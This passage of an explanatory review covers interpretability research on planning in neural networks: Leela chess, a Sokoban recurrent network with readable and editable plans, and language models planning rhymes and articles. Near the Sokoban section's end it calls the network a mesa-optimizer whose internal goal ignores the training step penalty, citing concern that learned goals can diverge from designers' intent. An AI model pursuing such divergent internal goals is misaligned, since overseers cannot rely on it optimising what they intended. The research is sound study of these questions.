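To find out what changes in the late layers, Sandmann and colleagues measured the kinds of moves each layer prefers. They used Stockfish 8's scores for properties such as king safety and threats. If π(m) is the probability a layer gives to move m, c(s) is a score for the current position and c(sₘ) is the score after the move, the layer's preference for that property is

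Σ π(m) [c(sₘ) − c(s)]

The early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers gave more weight to protecting Leela's king and reducing the opponent's threats.

They then changed these preferences directly. They used ordinary positions from games between computer programs to compute the direction in Leela's activations that most increases a given preference. Adding or subtracting this direction makes Leela give the property more or less weight. The best results came from reducing the weight given to the opponent's threats at layer 13. With this change, Leela solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random directions helped much less.

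Puzzles favour aggressive play, so a more aggressive network would solve more of them even if no layer had found the solution before. In the set of 10,000, the intervention also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles that no layer had previously solved, so it does more than stop later layers from discarding correct moves. There is some evidence that it does this too. When the researchers steered Leela toward aggression as early as layer 2, the correct move's probability barely changed in the middle layers. About three quarters of the gain, measured in log odds, appeared in the final layer, where the correct move would otherwise have become less likely.

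For each forgotten puzzle, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that had generated Leela's training data. The search gave the correct move an average of 93.1 percent of its visits, so training on these positions would have taught Leela to play that move instead of the safe one. Most likely the positions never came up in training, and Leela applied to them a preference for safe moves that works well in ordinary games.

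The final layer improves play overall, adding about 600 rating points. The second-to-last layer still ranked a wrong first move highest in about 5,500 of the 23,601 solved puzzles, and ranked the right one highest in about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles. Across these two sets, the final layer therefore corrected more first moves than it spoiled.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) found a similar conflict between puzzles and games in BT4, the newer Leela network. When BT4 missed a puzzle, the solution was its second choice 71 percent of the time. Further training on puzzles alone improved its puzzle-solving more than any other method tested, but lowered its rating in games by roughly 260 points. Training it through self-play, with a penalty for abandoning moves the original network had rated highly, raised its puzzle score from 93.9 to 94.9 percent without weakening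 its play. The extra solutions came from puzzles where the original network had ranked the right move among its top choices, and none came from puzzles where it had given that move a probability of less than about 5 percent.

### What the value output adds

In 97.0 percent of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. In the queen sacrifice, the estimate for Black is 99.3 percent after the queen move and 0.2 percent after the pawn move. Leela doesn't have these estimates when it chooses a move, because they come from separate forward passes run after each move has been made on the board. It receives only the original position, for which the value output gives Black an 8.3 percent chance of winning.

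On average, Leela's estimated chance of winning a forgotten puzzle also rises, from 21.6 percent before the correct move to 75.6 percent after it. A program that tried every legal move and used the value output to evaluate each resulting position would solve nearly all these puzzles, but that would be search outside the network. In the single pass that selects the move, neither output indicates that the position is won.

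These figures also help to interpret p.b.'s test. The table shows the estimated chance of winning before any move, for puzzles Leela solves and puzzles it misses. For the Lichess puzzles, "missed" covers only the forgotten ones.

| Puzzles | Solution found | Solution missed |
|---|---|---|
| Composed mating problems | about 40% | about 30% |
| Filtered Lichess puzzles | 63.0% | 21.6% |

The gap is about four times as large on the filtered puzzles. This supports Jenner's view that Leela was often guessing in the composed problems, although the filtering also selects positions in which Leela is confident. A large gap doesn't prove that Leela calculates, because a network could learn that a familiar pattern usually wins.

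Sandmann and colleagues found another reason for caution. If V(s) is the value of a position and V(sₘ) its value after move m, a player who picks moves with probabilities π(m) should have

V(s) = Σ π(m) V(sₘ)

Leela roughly satisfies this equation. For forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives an average winning chance of 23.0 percent, close to the value output's 21.6 percent. The estimate therefore reflects all the moves Leela might make, not just its top choice. If Leela gave a mating move a probability of 40 percent and divided the rest among losing moves, 40 percent would be the correct estimate of its winning chance even if it had calculated the mate. The low estimates in p.b.'s test show uncertainty in Leela's choice of move, but they don't show how it arrived at its first choice.

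### Whether look-ahead guides the move

Bush and colleagues' third condition for planning is that plans influence what the agent does. In forgotten puzzles, look-ahead influences Leela's output but doesn't determine its move. In one mate-in-two puzzle, cutting the connection from the third move's square to the first move's square lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 percent. Leela's policy, played on its own, chooses the most probable move, so it would get this puzzle wrong with or without the connection.

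The difference matters more when Leela runs with its search program, because the search tries more probable moves sooner. Limited to eight positions per move, the complete engine solved 53.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles, and with 2,048 it solved 99.1 percent. When Sandmann and colleagues replaced the final move probabilities with those from the second-to-last layer, the engine solved 75.3 percent with eight positions. Information about future moves can therefore affect what the whole system plays even when the network's own first choice does not reflect it.

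The third condition applies better to individual decisions than to Leela as a whole. In many solved puzzles, look-ahead helps select the winning move. In forgotten puzzles, Leela is closer to the version of the counter program that plays out every line and then takes its move from a table. The resemblance is only partial, because Leela doesn't discard the look-ahead information entirely; something else outweighs it.

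It isn't known what the late layers respond to when they reject the sacrifice, and Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism. The layers might react to the sacrifice itself, as a cautious player might rule out giving up a queen before checking what follows. They might instead react to a predicted position in which the king looks exposed. In that case, Leela would be evaluating the line by its consequences, but doing so badly, which is compatible with planning. Changing the predicted result of the sacrifice, as in the counter game, would help distinguish these explanations.

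Nobody has yet redirected Leela's look-ahead in this way. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction for a future move often damaged Leela's play, but so did random changes of similar size. The team had no experiment in which inserting a different future move made Leela choose the first move leading to it. Jenner guessed that look-ahead always runs to some extent, but that simpler rules often decide the move without it. The forgotten puzzles are consistent with this guess, and they show that the simpler rules can decide the move even when they are wrong.

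## The Sokoban network: plans that are formed, revised and followed

Researchers changed the future moves represented in the activations of a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and the network followed the altered plan. Nobody has managed this with Leela. It is easier in Sokoban because the game has no opponent and no element of chance, so what happens next depends only on the network's own moves. Researchers can also draw the plan on the board as a set of arrows.

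The levels used for this research have an eight-by-eight playable area with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player moves one square at a time and pushes a box by walking into it. A push fails if a wall or another box is in the way. The level is solved when every box is on a target.

The player can push boxes but not pull them, so some mistakes are permanent. For example, a box pushed into a corner can't be moved again. Even pushing a box onto a target can make a level unsolvable if the box then blocks the only way to another target. A mistake may not cause trouble until many moves later, so it helps to look ahead. In 1997 Joseph Culberson proved that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means that a fast method for solving levels of every size is very unlikely to exist.

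In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network on Sokoban with model-free reinforcement learning. The network earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. The version that most later studies examine has three layers, and each layer stores two sets of 32 numbers for every square of the board. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers for that square and its eight neighbours with a summary of the whole board. The network runs all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a "tick". It is also recurrent, meaning that it keeps its stored numbers from one move to the next, so it can continue an unfinished calculation after a move.

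### Extra time to think

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, testing whether the network could handle unfamiliar levels, learn from little data and make good use of extra time, as a planner should. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 percent of new levels, compared with 84 percent for a network with a built-in procedure for simulating possible futures. Guez's network had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by just 3.5 percent on levels with seven.

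To test whether extra time helped, they held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running. On medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker network had failed ten times, the DRC's success rate rose by about 5 percent. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and found a gain of 4.7 percent from six extra steps. Performance dropped slightly with more than 16 extra steps. On the levels that the network solved only with extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

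Extra time would help with any calculation that takes several steps, so this may not be planning, even though it looks like it. The network might need the time to work out which squares the player can reach, which is a fact about the present. High success rates don't prove that the network plans either, since an ordinary network without recurrence solved 96 percent of the new levels.

Guez and colleagues knew that behaviour does not establish which mechanism produces it. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned from examples to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They preferred to define planning by what a system does rather than how it works.

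### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC that solved 97.3 percent of new levels and looked for plans in its activations. They guessed that the network would store its plan separately for each square of the board. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would step onto it later in the level and, if so, from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off it and, if so, in which direction. Each probe had five possible outputs: up, down, left, right and never.

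Each probe was very small, with 160 weights, and predicted the answer for a square from only one layer's 32 numbers for that square. Since "never" is the right answer for most squares, Bush and colleagues scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. They averaged the score over the five answers, so a perfect probe scores 1. Depending on the layer, the scores were 0.80 to 0.86 for the player's path and 0.87 to 0.93 for the boxes. Probes trained on the contents of the same square in the raw input scored about 0.23 for the path and 0.25 for the boxes. Including the eight neighbouring squares raised these scores to only 0.46 and 0.52.

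These probes are too simple to work out the future moves. Whether a box will cross an empty square may depend on a target at the other end of the board, but a linear probe reads the network's activations at only one square, so the network must have brought the information there. The probe that Taufeeque and colleagues trained for box pushes in 2024 predicted at least 90 percent of them correctly 50 steps in advance.

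Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a timed list of moves, such as left, left, up. They trained probes to predict the network's move one to ten steps ahead from all of a layer's activations across the whole board, but these did only a little better than probes trained on the raw input. The network seems to store where things will go without storing the time step of each move.

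This is strong evidence that the network forms plans, the first of the three conditions for planning. The arrows usually join into routes from boxes to targets, sometimes for the entire level.

### How plans grow and change

Reading the probes after every tick shows the plan being built. Routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet, and several can grow during the same tick. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, a standard way of shortening a search by starting from both ends.

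The network also revises plans that would fail. In one level, the first route took a box down a short corridor to the nearest target. The player could never have got behind the box to finish the push, and the box would have cut off another part of the level. After a few more ticks, the arrows showed a longer route for the same box. In other levels, two routes ended at the same target until one switched to a different target.

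The researchers also changed levels during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network formed a new route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan switched to it in three of their five examples and stayed the same in the other two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop improving them.

These examples are suggestive, but Bush and colleagues designed the levels by hand and chose which ones to show. They also tested the network on 1,000 ordinary levels, holding the player still for five steps to give it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the plan read from the activations matched what the network later did more and more closely, though this could still be the gradual refinement of one guess.

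A more informative experiment used levels with a trap. The player starts beside a box, which is next to a target at the mouth of a corridor. Pushing the box onto the target earns a point at once but blocks the corridor, which has another box and target at its far end. The player has to push the first box out of the way instead.

Bush and colleagues made 80 such levels for each of four corridor lengths. The table shows how many extra steps the network needed to solve at least half of them.

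| Corridor length | Extra steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

The right first push does not depend on the corridor's length, so a network that recognised the trap from the squares around the entrance alone should not need more time for longer corridors. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the player's planned path grows backward from the far end, and the first push changes once the path reaches the entrance. So information about a later part of the plan has to travel back to the present decision, which takes longer when the corridor is longer.

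In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the trained network often walked the player in a small loop, returning to the same square without touching a box. Most of these loops seem to give the network time to plan, even though each step costs points, but some may be accidents. Most began within the first five steps of a level, when the plan was still poor, and the plan improved about 60 percent faster per step during loops than at other times. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early loops. When the researchers made the player stand still for as many steps as a loop would have taken, it then followed the same path as it had after the loop for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels.

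### Changing the plan

To find out whether the network follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the network took the short route. They then edited its activations with the directions their probes had learned. If g is the set of 32 numbers for a square and w is the probe's direction for the desired answer, the edit is

g′ = g + w

They added the direction for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the direction for the appropriate arrow to the first square of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random directions of similar size. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each kind.

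| Layer edited | Player's path | Random control | Box's path | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits sometimes did surprisingly well, and their success varied widely between random directions, so the result for boxes at layer 1 is less convincing than the rest. In the other cases, the edits clearly worked by changing the plan. The researchers added only the first arrow of the long route, but the arrows read from the activations afterwards formed the complete route.

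Bush and colleagues also tested whether inserting a later move would change the first one. They took 200 levels with the corridor trap, none of which the network could solve without extra time. At the mouth of the corridor, they inserted the arrow for the player stepping inside, which comes later in the correct solution. At layer 2, this one arrow was often enough to make the network push the box out of the way first and solve the level. Inserting the correct push for the box itself did no better than a random edit at layer 2 but worked much better at layer 3, so the network may check its plans for conflicts at some point between the two layers.

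Both experiments used simple levels designed for the purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their 2024 network on 24,000 positions from difficult standard levels, using a more precise edit. Changing a box's planned direction had the intended effect in 49.3 percent of cases. Many failures were pushes that would have left the box stuck, for instance against a wall. The rate was 82.5 percent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously trapping the box. The corresponding rates for the player's path were 7.1 and 20.7 percent, perhaps because the player's moves mostly follow from where the boxes have to go.

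The edits show that plans influence behaviour, which is the third condition. They are weaker evidence for the second, that the network evaluates its plans, since a network that executed its arrows without checking them would also follow edited ones. The network's resistance to bad pushes suggests that it does check them, but researchers had to look at the weights to see what it checks.

### Path channels and extension kernels

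Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan without probes. They used the second set of 32 numbers that each layer stores for every square. Each of these numbers, taken across the whole board, forms a map called a channel, so the three layers have 96 channels. In 20 of them, a strong value on a square means that a box there will be pushed in a particular direction. Another 10 show the player's direction of movement in the same way, and 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, some mark targets or hold the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

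Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves further ahead. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times. If the first box will go right and the second down, the long-term channel holds "down" until the first box has passed, and then the short-term channel holds it.

To test whether these channels carry the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information that groups of channels had stored earlier, so the network had to recompute it from the current board. Erasing it from the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Because the first group is larger, they also tried 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3 percent. The network depends much more on its stored plan than on the rest of its stored information, though the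 10.5 percent drop shows that the labeled path channels don't hold everything useful.

The routes grow because of the network's kernels, the small grids of weights with which a layer combines a square with its neighbours. Let r(x, y) be the value on a square in a channel for pushes to the right, with x increasing to the right. Leaving out everything else the network does, one update is roughly

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + a r(x − 1, y) + b r(x + 1, y)

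where a and b are positive. The term with a extends a route forward. If the plan pushes a box right from the square at x − 1, the box will land on x, and the plan continues with another push to the right. The term with b does the same backward from a target. Other kernels let a route turn by passing the value to a channel for a different direction. Their weights are smaller, so routes tend to go straight until something stops them.

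These weights encode a rule that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right, which is part of a transition model. The known representations of moves' effects in Othello-GPT concern moves already played, whereas the Sokoban network applies its rule to pushes it hasn't made and may never make.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a route from growing through them. The same kernels that extend a route also carry negative values back along it, erasing a route that ends badly, starting from its far end. The channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so the network keeps the strongest direction.

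A small level shows how these parts work together. Walls surround the grid below, and the empty cells are floor.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | player | | | |
| **b** | | box | | |
| **c** | | | wall | wall |
| **d** | | | | target |

The box could go right or down from b2. Two pushes to the right would put it on b4, where walls to the right and below would trap it permanently. The solution is to push it down twice and then right twice. In the simplified version of the algorithm below, each round moves every value by one square, and a route turns only if it can't go straight.

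| Round | Route starting right | Route starting down | Route back from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Right" on b2 | "Down" on b2 | "Right" on d3 |
| 1 | "Right" on b3 | "Down" on c2 | "Right" on d2 |
| 2 | No way on from b4, so a negative value appears there | Reaches d2 and meets the route from the target | Joined |
| 3 | The negative value spreads to b3 and cancels "right" | Complete | |
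| 4 | The negative value reaches b2 and weakens "right" | "Down" on b2 is now stronger and suppresses "right" | |

The player then pushes the box down. This first push depends on what would happen to the box two squares further on, and the procedure has chosen a possible route over an impossible one. Unlike AlphaZero's search program, it does this without playing out the level one position at a time, and it never represents the board as it would be after two pushes. The example leaves out the player's path, which the real network computes in separate channels.

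Taufeeque and colleagues tested the pruning step on a large level where a route ran into a wall. When they forced the negative values at the wall to be positive, the network kept the route and its plan went through the wall. They repeated the test on positions from 512 levels where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1 percent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 percent in the short-term ones. A lower figure is expected for the short-term channels because their negative values also come from the competition between directions.

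The researchers tested the competition in a level with two equally good routes. Both routes were active at first, and then one suppressed the other. After they removed the connections between the two directions, both stayed active.

The mechanism also explained why the network failed on large boards and suggested a fix. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls, and on much larger ones its routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and update the stored plan by 1.2 so that values would persist over longer distances. Because the network's final stage accepts only the original board size, they replaced it with a small probe that reads the next move. The unmodified network could solve one winding level at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30. With the stronger weights, it solved a 40-by-40 version. The paper's main text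 gives the factor as 1.4, but its detailed description reports that 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop. Stronger weights evidently make routes last longer but also make bad routes harder to abandon.

### How the network judges a route

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They found no sign that it assigned a value to each plan. A probe could read the network's overall estimate of its future reward almost perfectly, but the probe was probably just counting the squares the player would cross. The number of extra steps a level required was also only weakly related to the number of positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

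The later work revises this account because it found two routes active at once and a mechanism that selects one. This is search in a modest sense, since the network generates alternatives and compares them. But it compares the strengths of their activations, so the route it selects depends on what makes an activation strong.

The network normally prefers short routes only because they are complete sooner. In one level, a box could reach its target by a route of 7 squares or one of 13. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with both routes partly drawn, each two squares short of the target, and it chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter route two squares short, it chose the shorter one. The network lost points for every step in training, so a planner that added up the predicted rewards would have chosen the shorter route both times.

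Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations to a value function, which in reinforcement learning estimates how much reward will follow from an action. Targets contribute positive values, obstacles contribute negative ones, and both spread back to the push under consideration. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because these values reflect whether a route reaches a target and whether something blocks it, but not how long the route is.

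A plan can be evaluated by its predicted consequences even if the evaluation is incomplete, so this seems enough to meet the second condition in a limited form. The evidence for it is weaker than for the other two. Making the negative values at a wall positive comes close to the decisive test from the counter game, because it removes the signal that a route has failed, and the bad route then survives. But the large test measured only whether part of the plan stayed active, not whether the player made a different move.

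The known mechanism also evaluates routes for one box at a time, but the hardest part of Sokoban is often deciding the order in which to move several boxes. Plans do change when two boxes are heading for the same target, and the corridor experiments show that one box's route can depend on the need to reach another. Nobody has traced how the network takes other boxes into account in these cases. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes which plan it chooses. In one level from their 2024 study, the network keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target until time runs out.

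They nevertheless describe the network as a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues introduced this term in 2019 for a trained system that pursues its own goals through internal optimisation, and were concerned that those goals might differ from the ones its designers intended. The Sokoban network seems to have such a goal, connecting boxes to targets, which differs from the training reward by ignoring the penalty for each step. The difference is harmless here. Whether "optimizer" is the right word depends on whether a comparison that mostly favours the first route to connect counts as optimisation.

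### A network shaped like the puzzle

Both Sokoban and the DRC make a plan unusually easy to find. The network stores separate numbers for each square, so the researchers knew where to look for the plan. Its kernels move information between neighbouring squares, just as a push moves a box, so the network needed only simple weights to extend a route. Boxes and targets are also obvious starting points for a search from both ends, which few other tasks would allow.

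Taufeeque and colleagues also found path channels, extension kernels and competition between directions in four more DRCs trained from different starting weights, so the result doesn't depend on a single training run. In the original network, the competition appeared within the first 1 percent of training. Bush and colleagues tracked their own network early in training and found that it began to benefit reliably from extra time only once its plans were readable.

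A network doesn't need recurrence to form a plan either. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on a network that has no memory between moves, and the probe predicted the directions of box pushes with an F1 score of 84.5 percent. That network computes its plan afresh at every move, and the plan improves from layer to layer instead of over time. But like the recurrent network, it stores its activations on a grid, and nobody has worked out its algorithm in as much detail as the recurrent network's. Bush and colleagues report preliminary evidence of planning in a DRC that plays a simplified Pac-Man, which is also played on a grid. They leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an environment that isn't laid out on a grid.

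## Language models: upcoming words that are encoded and sometimes used

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, gives the example of a language model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The model would have no plan, but a probe could still predict from its activations the number three steps ahead, because a fixed rule determines that number from the current one.

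Each forward pass of a language model gives probabilities only for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In ordinary text, probes can detect little about the tokens after that. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that probes did worse with every further token, and that eight tokens ahead they did about as well as guesses based only on how common each token is.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) applied probes to a model while it wrote out its reasoning. For each of the next two tokens, the probe's top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time. Probes could predict further ahead only in tasks whose written solutions follow a regular pattern, the tasks most like counting in twos.

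### Information that happens to be useful later

Activations would contain some information about later words even if the model computed only what it needed to predict the next one. In a text about a dentist, a representation of dentistry helps to predict the next word and will probably help with the tenth word too. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call such information "breadcrumbs". The alternative is "pre-caching", in which the model computes something that doesn't help with the next word, for use in a later forward pass.

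Training can encourage pre-caching because a transformer's later passes read activations from earlier positions. Let ℓⱼ be the prediction error at position j, and let θᵢ be the network's weights as used at position i. Training adjusts the weights according to

Σ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, summed over all i ≤ j

The terms with i = j improve each position's own prediction, while those with i < j make the computation at one position more useful for later predictions. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without the i < j terms. These models can use breadcrumbs, but their training doesn't encourage pre-caching, so their extra error shows how much pre-caching normally helps.

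Computing values in advance greatly reduced error in an artificial task. At each position, the model received a random number x and had to output either x or the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small transformer, but it can compute one at each position and add them up when needed. Normal transformers learned to do this, although the sine computed at a position doesn't help with the output there. When 30 percent of the positions required the sum, the normal model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03.

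On ordinary language, by contrast, a normal model the size of GPT-2 had an error of 3.28 and a myopic one 3.40, compared with 5.33 for a model that could not read earlier positions at all. Breadcrumbs therefore provided almost all the benefit of the earlier text. The gap between normal and myopic models grew with size in a second family of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation for a newer model, Gemma 2, in which pre-cached features contributed less to predicting tokens up to five positions ahead than features with an immediate use.

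However, whether a model uses breadcrumbs or pre-caching doesn't determine whether it plans. The transformers that stored sines were pre-caching, but they had no plan. A representation of a later word can also be useful immediately. To choose "an" over "a" before writing "accountant", a model needs a representation of the coming word. Myopic training would still reward that representation, because it improves the next prediction. A small gap on average text therefore doesn't settle whether a model plans in the particular places where planning would help.

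### A rhyme chosen before the line

Rhyming verse is one such place, since the last word of a line has to fit both the rhyme and everything before it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, completes a couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

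The researchers had trained a second network to imitate part of the model's computation with 30 million "features", few of which are active on any one input. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a particular word. The researchers traced which features influenced which to form a hypothesis about how the model chose its words, then tested it by changing the features' activity in the original model.

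The sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to find a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed both words at the line break and inserted "green", the model's final word changed, but the same intervention at any other token had no effect.

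The earlier words in the line changed too. The "rabbit" feature promoted features that lead to comparisons, which helps explain why the model used "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model could write "His hunger was a powerful habit", with no comparison. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, inserting "green" led to a line about a meadow.

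This is much better evidence than a successful probe, because changing the represented future word also changed the words the model wrote before it. But "green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so the insertions show how a target word guides the line, not how the model normally picks that word. The researchers also found features for the final word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed those features in the other poems or the model often improvises. They describe their examples as successes from a method that gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of prompts.

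### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen turned these two effects into a definition. A model engages in latent planning if it has a representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write that word later.
2. Backward planning: it also causes the model to write a context that leads up to the word.

Forward planning alone is a weak condition. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may immediately represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital, so the early representation doesn't affect the choice of that word. Backward planning requires information about a future word to affect the current choice, which makes it a form of look-ahead.

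Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", which should lead to "an accountant". All five models wrote "a" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it. Only the largest model reached 80 percent on cases that called for "an", which is rarer, and the two smallest always wrote "a". A similar test asked how many dogs remain when four out of five leave. Some of the smaller models wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could work out the number but didn't use it in time to choose the verb.

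In the 14B model, a feature for "accountant" was active before the article and promoted other features that lead to "an". Switching off such features made the models worse at choosing "an". When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features' activity by five often corrected the mistake, even in the 4B and 8B models, while boosting random features did not help. The interventions hardly affected cases that called for "a", probably because "a" is the default and can be chosen without knowing the noun.

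The model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit rather than choosing the article to suit a later word. This is less plausible for "is 1", where the models also had features for the later word that affected the earlier one. The evidence for backward planning is therefore good, but only over a distance of one word.

The Qwen models planned much less when writing couplets, which require more planning. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60 percent of the time. It wrote most of the second line with little sign of preparing for the rhyme. Then features that detect the approaching end of the line caused it to attend to the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match.

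To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and inserted those from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40 percent of the time, which is substantial given how often they normally rhyme. The earlier words in the second line also changed, but they didn't make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers removed the last word from the original and altered versions of that line and had the model complete each with the new sound still inserted, it produced the new rhyme equally often from either version.

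A few features did promote words a shorter distance ahead. One promoted "night" shortly before the model wrote "in the night". Inserting features like this into simple stories sometimes led the larger models to write a whole phrase that ended in the chosen word. Such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning. The training text always supplies the correct earlier words, so a model that would have chosen "a" before "accountant" still predicts the next word after "an". Reinforcement learning on a model's own output doesn't correct earlier words this way, so it may encourage more planning.

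### Planning in smaller models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) attribute planning to models more readily in *What's the plan?*. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and argue that all of them plan. Their method uses average activations and doesn't need features. To change a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they averaged the activations at the end of many first lines with each rhyme, subtracted the "-ing" average from the "-ight" average, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token of a new poem. In nearly all the models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the correct rhyme does without this change.

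To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", a model that supplies "trick" must be relying on the words before it, because the line it had to rhyme with is gone. All the models restored the original rhyme more often than chance, and they recovered the new rhyme about as reliably from lines written under an altered one. The altered lines control for subject matter, since a poem about birds might lead to "wing" or "sing" whatever the planned rhyme. For these lines, the first line of the couplet stayed the same and only the target rhyme changed.

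The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues asked whether the second line makes the rhyme more likely than chance, while Hanna and Ameisen asked whether that line adds anything when the model is already being pushed toward the rhyme. A line can pass the first test if only its last few words set up the ending, as "bathed in a golden" sets up "light". In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the effect in four examples to two attention heads, which mattered mainly toward the end of the line. Both studies therefore support preparation over a few words but provide little evidence that smaller models shape a whole line around its ending.

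Maar and colleagues also asked questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart". Altering the activations at the end of the question changed both the noun and the article before it in all 23 models. This test measures whether the share of each article shifts in the right direction. A model can pass it without reliably choosing the right article, so the result is compatible with the poor scores of the smallest Qwen models.

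### Rhymes that are readable but not used

Most of these interventions changed activations at the last word of the first line. The sound of that word is a fact about text already in the input. Changing its representation changes the output, as changing a disc in Othello-GPT's board representation does, but it doesn't show that the model had already selected an ending for the next line. The model could keep the sound available and retrieve it when needed. The line break is a better place to look for evidence of an earlier selection, because its token has no sound to rhyme with.

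Ma and Rui compared the two positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. A probe at the line break could often predict the rhyming word, which was about eight tokens away. In the largest model of each family, the probe did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the new line. In the Gemma family, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1B to 38 at 27B.

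They then used activation patching to test whether the models used this information. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in "fright" in one prompt and "fear" in the other. The researchers copied activations from one prompt into the other and counted how often the generated line rhymed with the source prompt's word. The table shows the results for some of the larger models when the researchers patched all layers at one position.

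| Model | Rhyme redirected from the last word | Rhyme redirected from the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Patching a single layer there redirected the rhyme in up to 63 percent of attempts, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48 to 78 percent. The interval is wide because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts. Around layer 30, influence over the rhyme shifted from the last word to the line break. Five attention heads carried most of the information across, and patching the path through them redirected 57 percent of the rhymes.

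In the Qwen and Llama models, by contrast, the probe found information that had almost no effect on the rhyme, like the unused board in the smallest Othello network. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B, and Ma and Rui don't identify a cause. Maar and colleagues found the same pattern with their own method. The line break had a strong effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma 2 9B, a model that Ma and Rui did not test.

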